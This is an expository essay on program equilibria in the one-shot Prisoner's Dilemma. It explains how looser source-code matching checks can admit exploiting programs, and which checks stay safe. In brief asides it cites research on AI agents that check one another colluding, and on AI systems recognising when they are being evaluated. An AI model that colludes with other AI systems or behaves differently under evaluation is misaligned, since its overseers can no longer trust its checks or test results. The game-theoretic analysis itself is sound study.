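# Loosening the match between cooperating programs without admitting exploiters

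## Programs that cooperate with copies of themselves

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game for two players, each of whom chooses to cooperate or to defect without knowing what the other has chosen. In the one-shot version they play a single round, so neither can reward or punish the other afterwards. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, works with these payoffs:

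| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 each | 0 for you, 4 for the other |
| You defect | 4 for you, 0 for the other | 1 each |

A player scores one point more by defecting, whatever the other player does (4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects). Two players who see this will both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing their choice alone.

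The outlook for cooperation is better when the players are computer programs that can read each other's code. Open-source game theory studies this case. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, suggest applying it to smart contracts and to language models acting on human-written prompts. Cooperation between programs can also be unwelcome. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, use the theory to study collusion between AI agents that are supposed to check one another's work.

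### Submitting a program instead of a move

In a program game, each player submits a program that takes the opponent's source code as input and outputs a move. If one player submits p and the other submits q, the moves are p(q) and q(p), and the players receive the payoffs listed in the table for that pair of moves.

In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Tennenholtz had in mind software agents acting for their users on the internet. In his example, two programmers each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Each wants the other's space open and their own closed, which makes it a Prisoner's Dilemma. Tennenholtz started from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare with other files.

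The argument for defecting is that, with the opponent's move held fixed, you earn one point more by defecting. Reading helps because that move isn't fixed in a program game. The opponent's program reads yours, so changing your program may change the opponent's move.

A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, meaning a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one. If U₁ is the first player's payoff, then U₁(p, q) ≥ U₁(p′, q) for every program p′ that the first player could submit, and likewise for the second player. The program game can add a cooperative equilibrium, but the original game's equilibrium, mutual defection, remains an equilibrium too, as Duclaux and colleagues prove in general. If both players submit a program that ignores its input and defects, neither can do better by switching.

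For the game to be well defined, it must handle programs that run forever and never output a move. Tennenholtz avoids such programs by using a small language without loops, while Oesterheld allows a default move, such as defection, for programs that never finish. A program that compares the opponent's code with its own also needs access to its own code. The rules can supply it, or the author can write the program as a quine, which reconstructs its own text from a template stored inside it. Nakayama, in *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma*, uses a fixed-point theorem from the theory of computation to prove that suitable self-recognizing programs exist even when nothing supplies them with their own code.

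### The exact-match program

Here is a program that cooperates with its own copies and with nothing else:

```
if OPPONENT == ME:
    return COOPERATE
else:
    return DEFECT
```

OPPONENT and ME stand for the two source texts, and the double equals sign compares them character by character. Researchers call this program CliqueBot, but "exact-match program" describes it better. Oesterheld credits the idea to McAfee (1984) and to Howard's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988), with Rubinstein (1998) and Tennenholtz (2004) later showing the same result.

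If both players submit the exact-match program, both comparisons succeed, both programs cooperate, and each player earns 3. This is a program equilibrium. Suppose either player switches to a different program X while the opponent keeps the exact-match program. The opponent's comparison fails because the texts differ, so the opponent's program defects. The player who switched then earns 0 if X cooperates and 1 if X defects, which is at least 2 points less than before.

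The proof is short because it does not depend on what X does. X earns at most 1 whether it is a brilliant strategy or the same four lines with a comment added. Ignoring X's behavior also causes the problem described next.

The exact-match program also protects its author outside equilibrium. It cooperates only when it faces its own text, which then cooperates too, so its author always gets at least 1, the payoff from mutual defection. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls such a program unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

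Tennenholtz proves that the same trick works in any game with finitely many moves. Program equilibria can produce every combination of payoffs that the players could reach by independent (possibly random) play, provided each player gets at least the payoff the others could hold them down to, which is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In his construction, every player submits the same program, which compares the players' program texts, plays the agreed moves if they all match, and punishes anyone whose text is different.

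### Two honest authors and a space

Suppose Ada and Ben both want to cooperate, and both write the four lines above, but Ben accidentally types two spaces before the double equals sign where Ada typed one. Each program compares the texts, finds a difference and defects. Ada and Ben each earn 1 instead of 3, although their programs carry out the same idea.

Cooper and colleagues call equilibria of this kind "extremely fragile". Their example is nearly as innocent as Ben's, with someone from a different community writing a slightly different version. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes a bigger difference, where one program is written in C++ and the other in Python, so the two could never match, however carefully they were typed. Nakayama points out that infinitely many self-recognizing programs exist and that each of them recognizes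 none of the others, a limitation Howard had already noticed.

Ada and Ben can't easily fix this on their own. Ben would gain 2 points by submitting Ada's exact text, but he would have to know what it is. If each adopts the other's text, they swap programs and the texts still differ. A looser comparison, such as one that ignores spaces, helps only if both authors adopt it. If Ada alone rewrites her program this way, Ben's program still defects because her text now differs even more from his, and hers defects because his text lacks the new space-ignoring code.

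The result can be worse for Ben, depending on how his program obtains its own text. Suppose it is a quine and the extra space falls outside the stored template. The program then reconstructs its text without the extra space, which gives Ada's text, so it finds a match and cooperates. Ada's program detects the extra space and defects, so Ben gets 0 and Ada gets 4. Nakayama proves more generally that if a program computes the same function as a self-recognizing program but has a different text, it will cooperate with the original, and the original will defect against it. He calls such a program self-sacrificing.

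An alternative to comparing texts is to search for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate, or to run the opponent's code and copy the resulting move. Oesterheld shows that four programs of these types all cooperate with one another. The exact-match program defects against all four, even though its purpose is to cooperate. They also defect against it, except that one of them cooperates with a small fixed probability against any opponent.

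Still, these alternatives have drawbacks that a text comparison doesn't. Cooper and colleagues observe that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. They also show that programs that work by running their opponents can't reach all of Tennenholtz's payoffs unless they share a source of randomness. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, report an earlier verdict that exact matching is too fragile for practical use, which seems right. But that objection is to requiring an exact match, so a designer might reasonably keep the comparison and make it less strict.

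### A copy that defects

So suppose Ada makes hers less strict. She replaces the double equals sign with a function that tolerates up to ten edits, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character:

```
if NEARLY_SAME(OPPONENT, ME):
    return COOPERATE
else:
    return DEFECT
```

Ben writes the same program but accidentally types an extra space. The space counts as one edit, so both programs cooperate and both authors earn 3.

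Cora copies Ada's program and changes one word, so that the second line returns DEFECT instead of COOPERATE. This takes at most nine edits, which is within the limit, so Ada's program accepts Cora's as a copy and cooperates. Cora's program defects, because both of its branches now return DEFECT. Cora earns 4 and Ada earns 0.

Some terms will make it easier to talk about what went wrong. The matching check is the part of a program that decides whether the opponent counts as a copy, and its acceptance set is the set of all programs it accepts. For the exact-match program that set contains one text. For Ada's looser program it contains every text within ten edits of her own, including Ben's and Cora's. Cora's program is an exploiter, meaning a program that the check accepts and that defects against the program running the check. Accepting it is a false acceptance. The opposite error is a false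 rejection, which is rejecting a program that would have cooperated, and it is what cost Ada and Ben 2 points each over the space. (Strictly, Ben's original program did defect against Ada's. But it did so only because its own check had stumbled over the same space. Had both authors used a check that ignores spaces, both programs would have cooperated.)

Looking at one opponent at a time, a false rejection like the one between Ada and Ben is a larger loss for Ada than a false acceptance, since it leaves her with 1 instead of 3 rather than 0 instead of 1. If a fixed share r of the borderline programs would cooperate once accepted, and the rest were exploiters, accepting them all would earn her 3r on average and rejecting them all would earn her 1, so she should accept them whenever r is above one third.

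But this sum assumes that the share stays fixed, and it may not, because players in a program game choose what to submit. A player who expects to face Ada's looser program earns 3 by submitting a copy of it and 4 by submitting Cora's program. Two copies of Ada's program are therefore no longer in equilibrium. Accepting a single exploiter is enough to cause this, however many honest programs Ada's program also accepts. False rejections don't have this effect, since two copies of the exact-match program are in equilibrium even though it rejects nearly everything.

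Tolerating differences between programs can still work. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) gives a worked example with the same payoffs, in which each player submits only a threshold. A player's agent cooperates if the gap between the two thresholds, plus random noise between 0 and 1, is no more than that player's threshold. If both players submit 1, their agents always cooperate, and this is an equilibrium. A player who drops to 0.9 gains 0.2 points by defecting 20% of the time, but loses 0.3 points because the opponent then defects 10% of the time. A player can defect more only by becoming less similar, and the opponent's agent responds to the difference. Cora, by contrast, could defect by changing only the word that mattered, because counting edits gives that word no more weight than any other nine characters.

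Ada therefore needs an acceptance set that includes Ben's program and excludes Cora's. A human reader can easily tell those two apart, but many other candidates are less clear, such as programs with different variable names, translations into another language, or copies with redundant instructions added at the end. She could accept some of these without giving anyone a way to earn 4, but accepting others would also let in an exploiter.

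## Which programs a check can safely accept

Ada's check can safely accept a program if and only if that program cooperates with hers. If every program she accepts does, then two copies of her program are in equilibrium and nobody can take advantage of her. If even one of them defects against her program, she loses both guarantees.

### The condition, step by step

Let P be a program with a matching check. P cooperates with every program the check accepts and defects against every other program. Suppose that P is deterministic, so that it always makes the same move against the same opponent, and that its check accepts P itself. Then these three statements are either all true or all false:

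- Two copies of P are a program equilibrium.
- P is unexploitable.
- Every program that P accepts cooperates with P.

This is a derivation from the definitions, and it takes only a few lines.

P cooperates only with programs it accepts, so a program can exploit P only if P accepts it and it doesn't cooperate in return. P is therefore unexploitable exactly when every program it accepts cooperates with it.

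Now suppose that every program P accepts does cooperate with P. Two copies of P accept each other and earn 3 each. Suppose one player switches to another program q. If P accepts q, then q cooperates and the player still earns 3. If P rejects q, then P defects and the player earns at most 1. Neither player can earn more by switching, so the two copies are in equilibrium.

If instead P accepts an exploiter, two copies of P are not in equilibrium, as we saw with Cora's program. This derivation uses only the order of the payoffs, so it holds in every Prisoner's Dilemma. Duclaux and colleagues use one part of it, the step from "unexploitable" to "equilibrium", for a particular program that I discuss below.

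The assumption that P accepts itself matters. A program that accepts only CooperateBot, the one-line program that always cooperates, is unexploitable. But two copies of it reject each other and earn 1 each, and either author could earn 3 by submitting CooperateBot instead. The assumption that P is deterministic matters too, because a random or noisy check makes safety probabilistic. Safety also depends on which programs are permitted. If the rules ban programs longer than 100 lines, accepting a 101-line exploiter does no harm, because nobody can submit it.

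### Accepting programs that behave the same

Cora's program looked like Ada's but behaved differently, so Ada might try comparing behavior instead of text. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium—a program reasoning approach*, consider a program that cooperates if the opponent's program behaves the same way it does.

Say that q behaves the same as P if the two make the same move against every opponent. A check is sound for this relation if every program it accepts really does behave the same as P. (It may still reject some programs that do.)

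Such a check is safe because every program it accepts cooperates with P, which is the condition derived above. P accepts itself, so it cooperates when its opponent is P. Any program q that behaves the same as P therefore also cooperates with P.

No check can accept all the programs that behave the same as P and reject all the others. Van der Hoek and colleagues note that the question of whether two programs behave the same is undecidable, meaning that no procedure answers it correctly for every pair. For any computer program M, we can write a program q that counts the characters in its opponent's text and runs M for that many steps. Then q makes the move that P would make, unless M has stopped, in which case q makes the opposite move. This q always finishes, and it behaves the same as P exactly when M never stops. If a procedure could always recognize sameness, we could therefore use it to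 determine whether any given program stops, which Turing proved no procedure can do.

A sound check must therefore be incomplete, meaning that it rejects some programs that behave the same as P. These rejections don't make Ada less safe, because her program defects against every program it rejects, which guarantees her a payoff of at least 1.

Ada loses partners when her check fails to detect that another program behaves the same as hers. Suppose Ben submits such a program. Ada's program cooperates with itself, so Ben's cooperates with it too, but Ada's defects against Ben's. Ada earns 4 and Ben earns 0. If Ben can foresee this result, he has no reason to submit that program. If he protects himself by defecting, each of them earns 1, when a better check would have given them 3.

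### Only one opponent matters

Behaving the same as P is sufficient for safety but not necessary. The safety condition depends only on what q does against P, so q can behave differently from P against other opponents and still be safe.

CooperateBot shows how different a harmless program can be. Suppose Ada adds it to the exact-match program as a special case:

```
if OPPONENT == ME or OPPONENT == COOPERATEBOT:
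    return COOPERATE
else:
    return DEFECT
```

CooperateBot behaves very differently from Ada's program, for instance by cooperating with programs that always defect. But it cooperates with her program, so accepting it is safe, and two copies of her program are still in equilibrium. She gives up a point, since she could have earned 4 by defecting against CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues regard that as a serious fault in a program, but it doesn't let an opponent exploit her.

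The opposite case is a program that agrees with Ada's against every opponent except one:

```
if OPPONENT == ADAS_PROGRAM:
    return DEFECT
else:
    return ADAS_PROGRAM(OPPONENT)
```

The last line runs a stored copy of Ada's program on the opponent and returns the result. Duclaux and colleagues study a program with a similar exception, CupodTrollBot, which cooperates with everyone except one named opponent.

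Suppose Ada's check tries a candidate against a million opponents and accepts it if it always makes the same moves as her program. If her own program isn't among the million, the check accepts the program above, which then defects against hers, so its author earns 4 and Ada earns 0. Two copies of this exploiter cooperate with each other, earning their users 3 each, because each copy runs Ada's program on the other and Ada's program accepts it.

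The obvious remedy is to test the candidate against Ada's program, but if the test simply runs the candidate, it may never finish. A copy of her program would start its own check, which would run her program, which would start its check again, and so on. Van der Hoek and colleagues avoid running programs by using model checking, an automated method for verifying what a system will do. Their test checks how the opponent's program behaves when it faces the program doing the checking, which is the behavior that matters. To keep this manageable, they use decision trees whose branches depend on what the other players do, instead of ordinary programming languages. Even then, deciding whether a set of such strategies has a consistent outcome is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

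### Programs that read their own text

Comparing behavior is harder than it looks when programs read their own text, as any program that looks for copies of itself must somehow do. Renaming a variable doesn't change what most programs do. But if the rules give each program its own text, a copy of the exact-match program with OPPONENT changed to OTHER throughout defects against the original, just as Ben's program did because of the extra space.

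The code takes two inputs, the opponent's text and its own. Renaming a variable doesn't change the code's output for any given pair of inputs. But in the game the second input is the program's own text, which renaming changes. The original and renamed programs therefore make different moves against the same opponent, even though their code is equivalent.

A check that allows extra comments can accept an exploiter. Comments don't change how code runs, but they do change the program's text, which the check uses for comparison. Suppose Ada's program cooperates with any program that consists of its own text plus extra comments. Ben copies it and adds a comment with his name, so Ada's program cooperates with his. Ben's program runs the same check, but against its own longer text. Ada's program lacks his comment and fails the check, so Ben's program defects. Ben earns 4 and Ada earns 0.

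Ben's program is an exploiter whatever he intended, since the definition depends only on what the program does. Once it exists, anyone facing Ada's program can earn 4 by adding a comment to a copy of Ben's.

Ada can fix this by ignoring comments in both texts before comparing them. More generally, suppose a check accepts an opponent exactly when the two texts are alike in some respect, and suppose the following hold:

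- If one text is like another, the second is also like the first.
- Programs with alike texts give the same output whenever they receive the same two inputs.

Then every accepted program cooperates. If Ada's program accepts Ben's, their texts are alike, so Ben's code gives the same output as hers would on the same inputs. His program applies that code to the same two texts in the opposite order. Since order doesn't affect whether two texts are alike, it gets the same answer and cooperates. Ada's first attempt failed because order does matter when the test is whether one text "has extra comments".

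Ada could also keep a list of programs to accept. Barasz and colleagues discuss this and warn that the author must choose only programs that would cooperate with the new version, the one containing the list. Suppose Ada starts with the exact-match program and lists its old text as a friend:

```
if OPPONENT == ME or OPPONENT == OLD_VERSION:
    return COOPERATE
else:
    return DEFECT
```

The old version of Ada's program cooperated with copies of itself. But adding the list changed the program's text, so the old version doesn't recognize the new one and defects against it. Whenever Ada changes her check, she also changes the program that the accepted programs have to cooperate with.

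### When no check can help

In all these examples the programs can read each other's full text, so a designer who finds an exploiter can write a better check. Duclaux and colleagues also study games in which programs learn less. Each program receives a signal about its opponent in place of the opponent's text. (Formally, the signal is a probability distribution over the programs that the opponent might have submitted.)

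They say that a player has undetectable deviations if the player can always change their program's move without changing what the opponent sees. More exactly, take any program p that the player might submit, any signal that it might receive, and any move x. There must be a program r with two properties:

- The opponent's program receives the same signal about r as it would about p.
- When r receives the given signal, it makes move x.

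Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the program game's equilibria have exactly the same outcomes as the original game's. The theorem covers equilibria in which neither player chooses a program or a move at random. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

To prove this, suppose programs p and q are in equilibrium and make moves a and b. Let x be the first player's best reply to b. Since the first player has undetectable deviations, some program r looks the same as p to the opponent and makes move x on the signal that p receives about q. If the first player switches to r, then q receives the same signal as before and still makes move b. The first player then gets the payoff for playing x against b, which can't be more than the payoff for playing a against b, because p and q are in equilibrium. Hence a is a best reply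 to b. The same argument for the second player shows that b is a best reply to a, so the two moves are an equilibrium of the original game.

Conversely, every equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium, as it does when programs read each other's full text, because players can submit programs that ignore their input.

The first half of the proof also works for each player separately, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma, one player with undetectable deviations is enough to rule out cooperation. If only Ada has them, her move must still be a best reply, so her program must defect. Ben's program must then defect too, because he would earn 0 by cooperating and could get at least 1 by submitting a program that always defects.

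When programs can read each other's full text, no player can deviate undetected. The only program that looks the same as a program p is p itself, and a deterministic program can't both cooperate and defect on the same signal.

Giving programs too little information about their opponents is a different problem from writing a check that ignores available information. Suppose a tournament organizer tells each program only how many lines its opponent has. Any author can write a program of the same length that makes whichever move they like, so the theorem applies and no choice of programs can sustain cooperation. Now suppose the organizer supplies the full texts, but Ada writes a check that only counts lines. Her program is exploitable, and two copies of it are not in equilibrium. But two copies of the exact-match program still are, and Ada could submit that program instead.

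Testing a program from the outside can fall into either category. Duclaux and colleagues note that if you see only how a program behaves on a set of test inputs, its author can change its behavior on any other input without your noticing. Testing can deter this only if the program can't tell a test from the real interaction. They connect this to the concern that AI systems may recognize when someone is evaluating them.

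### Proving that the opponent will cooperate

A check that reads the opponent's code can also test directly for the property that safety requires. Critch and colleagues describe a program that does this by searching for a mathematical proof. It is called DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation":

```
if PROOF_SEARCH(k, "OPPONENT cooperates with ME"):
    return COOPERATE
else:
    return DEFECT
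```

The search succeeds if the statement in quotation marks has a proof of at most k characters in a fixed formal system, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers.

A formal system is sound if every statement it proves is true. Duclaux and colleagues use soundness to give a short proof that DupocBot is unexploitable. If DupocBot cooperates, it has found a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. The system is sound, so the opponent does cooperate.

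The proof makes no assumption about how the opponent is written or how it behaves toward other programs, and it works for every value of k. It does require that the proof system is sound and that the proof checker has no bugs that would let a false proof through. If the system could prove that a program cooperates when it actually defects, DupocBot could accept an exploiter.

Two copies of DupocBot would be safe even if each failed to find a proof and defected, so safety doesn't guarantee that they will cooperate. When Critch and colleagues asked roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members, around 95% expected the proof search to fail. Each copy would seemingly have to prove that the other finds a proof, which would require proving that the first finds one, and so on forever.

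Two copies of DupocBot cooperate if k is large enough. Let S be the statement that DupocBot cooperates with its copy. If S has a proof of at most k characters, DupocBot finds it and cooperates, which makes S true. The formal system can prove this "if" statement. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. That theorem implies that when k is large enough, S has a proof of at most k characters. DupocBot therefore cooperates with its copy, and since it is also unexploitable, two copies are in equilibrium.

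A related program, CIMCIC, searches for a proof of the weaker statement that if it cooperates, its opponent cooperates. This is the safety condition from the start of the section, applied to a single opponent. CIMCIC is also unexploitable, because it cooperates only after finding this proof, so whenever it cooperates, its opponent does too.

DupocBot still rejects some programs that would cooperate with it. Critch and colleagues observe that an opponent must cooperate in a way DupocBot can verify, so an honest author whose code is too tangled to analyze gets no reward. Increasing k lets DupocBot accept some of these programs, but no k is large enough for all of them. An argument that Duclaux and colleagues use for another program can be adapted to show this. Suppose a program q searches for a proof, of at most k characters, that q cooperates with DupocBot. If q finds one, it defects, and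 otherwise it cooperates. If such a proof existed, q would defect and the sound system would have proved something false, which is impossible. So there is no such proof, and q cooperates. DupocBot searches for the same proof with the same limit, so it finds nothing and defects.

Nobody is likely to write q in practice, but a less artificial case is unresolved. CupodTrollBot cooperates with DupocBot only because its own search fails. To accept CupodTrollBot, DupocBot would have to prove that this search fails. Duclaux and colleagues show that whether such a proof fits within the limit depends on an open question in logic. If it doesn't fit, DupocBot earns 4 and CupodTrollBot earns 0, so here too, rejecting CupodTrollBot doesn't hurt DupocBot's author.

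A designer can make such a check more permissive without making it less safe. Barasz and colleagues give the example of PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. The second requirement stops PrudentBot from cooperating needlessly with CooperateBot. If the designer allows stronger axioms in the search for the second proof, more opponents can pass. Each must still meet the first requirement, so none is an exploiter.

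The number of programs a check accepts is therefore a poor measure of its safety. FairBot, a version of DupocBot with no limit on proof length, is unexploitable even though it accepts infinitely many programs, including every program that Peano arithmetic can prove always cooperates. Ada's program accepts just two texts when the old version is on its list, and one of them defects against her.

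## Ways to loosen the match and what each lets in

Proof search tests directly whether an opponent cooperates. Ada may prefer to go on comparing texts and simply ignore some of the differences between them. Here is a longer version of her program, in Python, to try this on:

```
def play(me, other):
    mine = READ(me)
    theirs = READ(other)
    if DIFFER(mine, theirs):
        size = len(mine + theirs)
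        return DEFECT
    return COOPERATE
```

The names `me` and `other` stand for the two submitted programs, and READ fetches a program's source text. DIFFER checks whether two texts count as different, and each way of loosening the match redefines DIFFER. The fifth line computes a number that the program never uses, as leftover lines in real programs often do. The program has 40 tokens, counting each word, symbol and punctuation mark as one token and ignoring layout.

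We saw that a check like this is safe if the order of the two texts doesn't affect its answer and if texts that count as alike give the same output on the same inputs. Ada can easily get the first property with a normalizer, a procedure that rewrites source code into a standard form. DIFFER then normalizes both texts and compares the results character by character, so swapping the texts doesn't change the answer. She still has to make sure that programs with the same standard form compute the same thing.

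### Identical texts

Even an exact comparison depends on things outside the text. Ada's program doesn't define READ, DIFFER or `len`. If each player supplies their own library, Cora can submit Ada's exact text together with a DIFFER that always returns yes. Ada's program finds a perfect match and cooperates, while Cora's defects. A program that reads a file or setting its owner controls has the same weakness.

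In 2013, members of the forum LessWrong wrote programs that received each other's source code and played one round of the prisoner's dilemma against every other entry. The rules in the announcement thread, *prisoners dilemma with visible source code*, barred programs from opening files, and the organizer later extended the ban to all input and output. Programs could still read the clock and draw random numbers, so two with identical source code could have made different moves.

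From here on, suppose that the game gives every player the same library, that no player can alter it, and that programs cannot access files, clocks or random numbers.

### Spacing and comments

If DIFFER ignores spacing and comments, Ada's program accepts Ben's despite his extra space. It also accepts copies with blank lines, a comment naming the author, or two-space indents instead of Ada's four.

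But Python uses indentation to decide which lines belong to an `if`. Cora takes Ada's program and moves one line four spaces to the left:

```
    if DIFFER(mine, theirs):
        size = len(mine + theirs)
    return DEFECT
    return COOPERATE
```

Cora's program now reaches `return DEFECT` whatever the result of the comparison. It differs from Ada's program by only four spaces, so if Ada's check deletes all spaces before comparing, the two texts come out identical and the exploiter passes.

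Ada should therefore ignore only the spacing and comments that the language ignores. The easiest way is to split both texts with the language's tokenizer and compare the tokens. Python's tokenizer preserves spaces inside quotation marks. It also turns each change of indentation into a token, so Cora's program fails the comparison. Ada can't safely ignore every comment, because a comment in the first two lines of a Python file can name a character encoding, which changes how Python reads the rest of the file.

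### Variable names

Ben might write `a` and `b` where Ada wrote `mine` and `theirs`. To accept his program, the normalizer can rename the variables to `v1`, `v2` and so on, in order of first appearance. This is safe for variables that the program itself introduces (`me`, `other`, `mine`, `theirs` and `size` in Ada's program), as long as different variables get different names.

The other names get their meaning from outside the program, so they have to stay as they are. If the normalizer replaced every name with the same placeholder, `return COOPERATE` and `return DEFECT` would become the same text, and Cora could pass the match by copying Ada's program and changing only the last word to DEFECT.

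Numbering all the names catches this, because Ada's program contains two different moves and Cora's repeats one. So Cora swaps them instead:

```
    if DIFFER(mine, theirs):
        size = len(mine + theirs)
        return COOPERATE
    return DEFECT
```

In both programs, the move that appears first gets the lower number, so the standard forms are identical. Cora's program cooperates with programs that don't match it and defects against those that do, including Ada's.

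One participant in the LessWrong tournament posted the exact-match program, and another replied that the comparison should ignore anything that doesn't affect what a program does, such as variable names. The second participant conceded that a perfect version would have to solve the halting problem, and suggested a fast approximation that would reject equivalent programs if they were too complex.

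That is a sound but incomplete check, which seems the right thing to aim for. The hard part is ensuring that the approximation errs only by rejecting. The tournament described in *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* didn't test the idea much, because its rules barred entrants from copying each other's code. Of the 21 entries, the top three ignored their opponents' source code and moved at random.

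### Order and dead code

Ben might also read his opponent's text before his own, which swaps the second and third lines, and he might delete the line that computes `size`. Neither change affects what the program does.

A normalizer can safely swap two neighboring lines if neither changes anything the other uses and neither can end the program. If Ada ignores order altogether, for instance by stripping the indentation and sorting the lines alphabetically, her check also accepts Cora's program, which has the same lines as Ada's but with `return COOPERATE` and `return DEFECT` swapped.

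Dead code is code that has no effect on the output. The line that computes `size` qualifies because nothing uses the result. But an unused result isn't enough, as Cora can show by adding a loop just before `return COOPERATE`:

```
    while not DIFFER(mine, theirs):
        pass
```

The loop computes nothing, so a careless normalizer deletes it, which leaves Ada's program. But when the texts match, the loop runs forever. If the rules treat a program that never returns a move as defecting, Cora earns 4 and Ada earns 0. A normalizer may therefore delete code only if the code is sure to finish or the program can never reach it.

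The LessWrong tournament used its payoffs to discourage such tricks. An entry that failed to answer scored as if it had cooperated, while its opponent scored as if it had faced a defector. Ada would still have lost 3 points because of Cora's loop, but Cora would have earned no more than by cooperating.

Ada also can't conclude that a line is dead because no test run has reached it, since it may run only against her program.

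### Proven equivalences

Many programmers would write the test the other way around, as Ben does here:

```
    if not DIFFER(mine, theirs):
        return COOPERATE
    return DEFECT
```

Two rewrite rules turn this into Ada's version, except for the unused line. One swaps the two moves and puts `not` in front of the condition. The other cancels a double `not`.

A rewrite rule is sound if the code gives the same output on every input before and after the change. If a chain of rewrites leads from Ada's program to Ben's and each follows a sound rule, the two programs give the same outputs, however long the chain is. Ada therefore has to verify each rule only once and can then combine the rules freely.

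Equality saturation is a way to search through such combinations. It groups pieces of code into classes whose members are supposed to be equivalent. When a rule matches a piece of code, the tool keeps the original, adds the rewritten version and merges their classes, as *egg* (2020) describes. To test whether two programs are equivalent, you add both at the start and see whether their classes merge, as *Rewrite Rule Inference Using Equality Saturation* (2021) explains.

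The search seldom runs out of new code to add. *Equality saturation theory exploration à la carte* (2026) notes that in practice it needs limits, such as on the number of rounds or the size of the collection. If the search stops too soon, Ada's check rejects an equivalent program, which is safe as long as both players' searches stop at the same point. With a limit in seconds, Ada's program might find the match on a fast machine and cooperate, while Ben's runs out of time on a slow one and defects. Ben would then exploit Ada by accident. It is better to limit the number of rounds, and to sort the two texts into a fixed order first so that both programs run the same search.

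Everything depends on the rules being sound. *Better Together* (2023) gives the example of rewriting √(x²) as x, which is correct only if x isn't negative. For x = −1 the root is 1, but the rule gives −1. If Ada's check includes this rule, Cora can replace the last line of Ada's program with:

```
    return COOPERATE if sqrt((-1)**2) == -1 else DEFECT
```

When the program runs, the root is 1, the condition is false and the line returns DEFECT. But the rule rewrites the root as −1, which makes the condition true, and sound rules then reduce the line to `return COOPERATE`. The check therefore accepts Cora's program as equivalent to Ada's.

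A merge combines two whole classes, so everything equivalent to Cora's program now counts as equivalent to Ada's. That includes the program that ends in `return DEFECT`, because correct arithmetic reduces Cora's line to that. The same argument works if any two pieces of code, x and y, replace the two moves. Arithmetic reduces the expression to y and the bad rule reduces it to x, so this one unsound rule lets the check prove that any two programs are equivalent.

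Attaching a condition to the rule fixes this. *Optimism in Equality Saturation* (2025) describes rules that apply only once an analysis has established some fact about the code, which here would be that x isn't negative. Designers don't always want to do this. *Better Together* discusses Herbie, a tool that rewrites formulas to reduce rounding errors. Herbie's unsound rules caused many bugs, but removing them would make the tool useless on much of its benchmark. Someone writing a matching check has more reason to remove such rules, because an opponent chooses the code and will look for cases where a rule fails.

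Another approach is to analyze the two programs side by side. *Abstract Semantic Differencing via Speculative Correlation* (Partush and Yahav, 2014) presents SCORE, a tool that compares a program with a patched version of it. SCORE overestimates the differences between the two, so when it finds none, the programs are equivalent. Testing, by contrast, can miss differences.

Analyzing each program separately and comparing the summaries would not give this guarantee. Partush and Yahav's example has two loops that print a counter i as it rises from 0 toward 2n, one in steps of 1 and the other in steps of 2. A standard analysis summarizes both as 0 ≤ i ≤ 2n, so the summaries match even though the loops print different numbers. SCORE therefore steps through both programs together and tracks whether matching variables are equal.

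This produces some false differences, which would be false rejections in a matching check, though Partush and Yahav report few of them in their tests. SCORE also works mainly on numerical code. It treats a function call that it can't analyze as a black box that returns equal results for equal arguments, provided that the function's text hasn't changed or the tool has already proved the two versions equivalent. For Ada this would be sound only if the function depends only on its arguments, which again requires a shared library.

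### A free region

So far Ada has tried to accept only programs that compute the same thing as hers. She could instead require only part of the program to match and let each author write the rest. A participant in the LessWrong thread proposed cooperating with any program whose first 117 characters match your program's and using some other strategy against all others.

Ada can do this by replacing `return DEFECT` with `return STRATEGY(other)` and having DIFFER compare only the shared lines. Each author then defines STRATEGY below them. Her program can now cooperate with people who disagree with her about how to treat strangers. Two programs with the same shared lines cooperate before either runs its own STRATEGY, so neither author has to inspect the other's. (Each author still has to inspect their own, since a STRATEGY that cooperates too readily lets outsiders exploit it.)

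For this to be safe, nothing in the free region may run before the shared lines have chosen a move, or change what those lines mean. Cora breaks the second requirement by copying the shared lines exactly and adding one line at the bottom of the file:

```
COOPERATE = DEFECT
```

Python looks up the name COOPERATE only when `play` runs, and by then that name refers to DEFECT. Ada can forbid the free region from assigning any name that the shared lines use, but she also has to block indirect assignments, such as code that builds an assignment as a string and executes it. A clone team used a free region in a 2020 tournament, and one of its members found a way around the check.

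### Near matches

The loosest check accepts any program that is close enough, measured by the number of edits or by a similarity score. The cutoff is the check's tolerance.

Suppose Ada requires 95% of the tokens to agree. Cora copies Ada's 40-token program but changes the last token from COOPERATE to DEFECT. The two programs are still 97.5% identical, so Ada's check accepts an exploiter.

Ben's honest variants score lower than Cora's program. If he renames `mine`, which occurs three times, 37 of the 40 tokens agree and he scores 92.5%. If he deletes the unused line, he loses eight tokens and scores 80%. Ada's threshold rejects both of his programs and accepts Cora's. To keep Cora out, Ada would need a threshold above 97.5%, which allows no changed tokens in a 40-token program. A one-token change is even harder to exclude in longer programs, since in a thousand tokens it lowers the score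 by only 0.1%.

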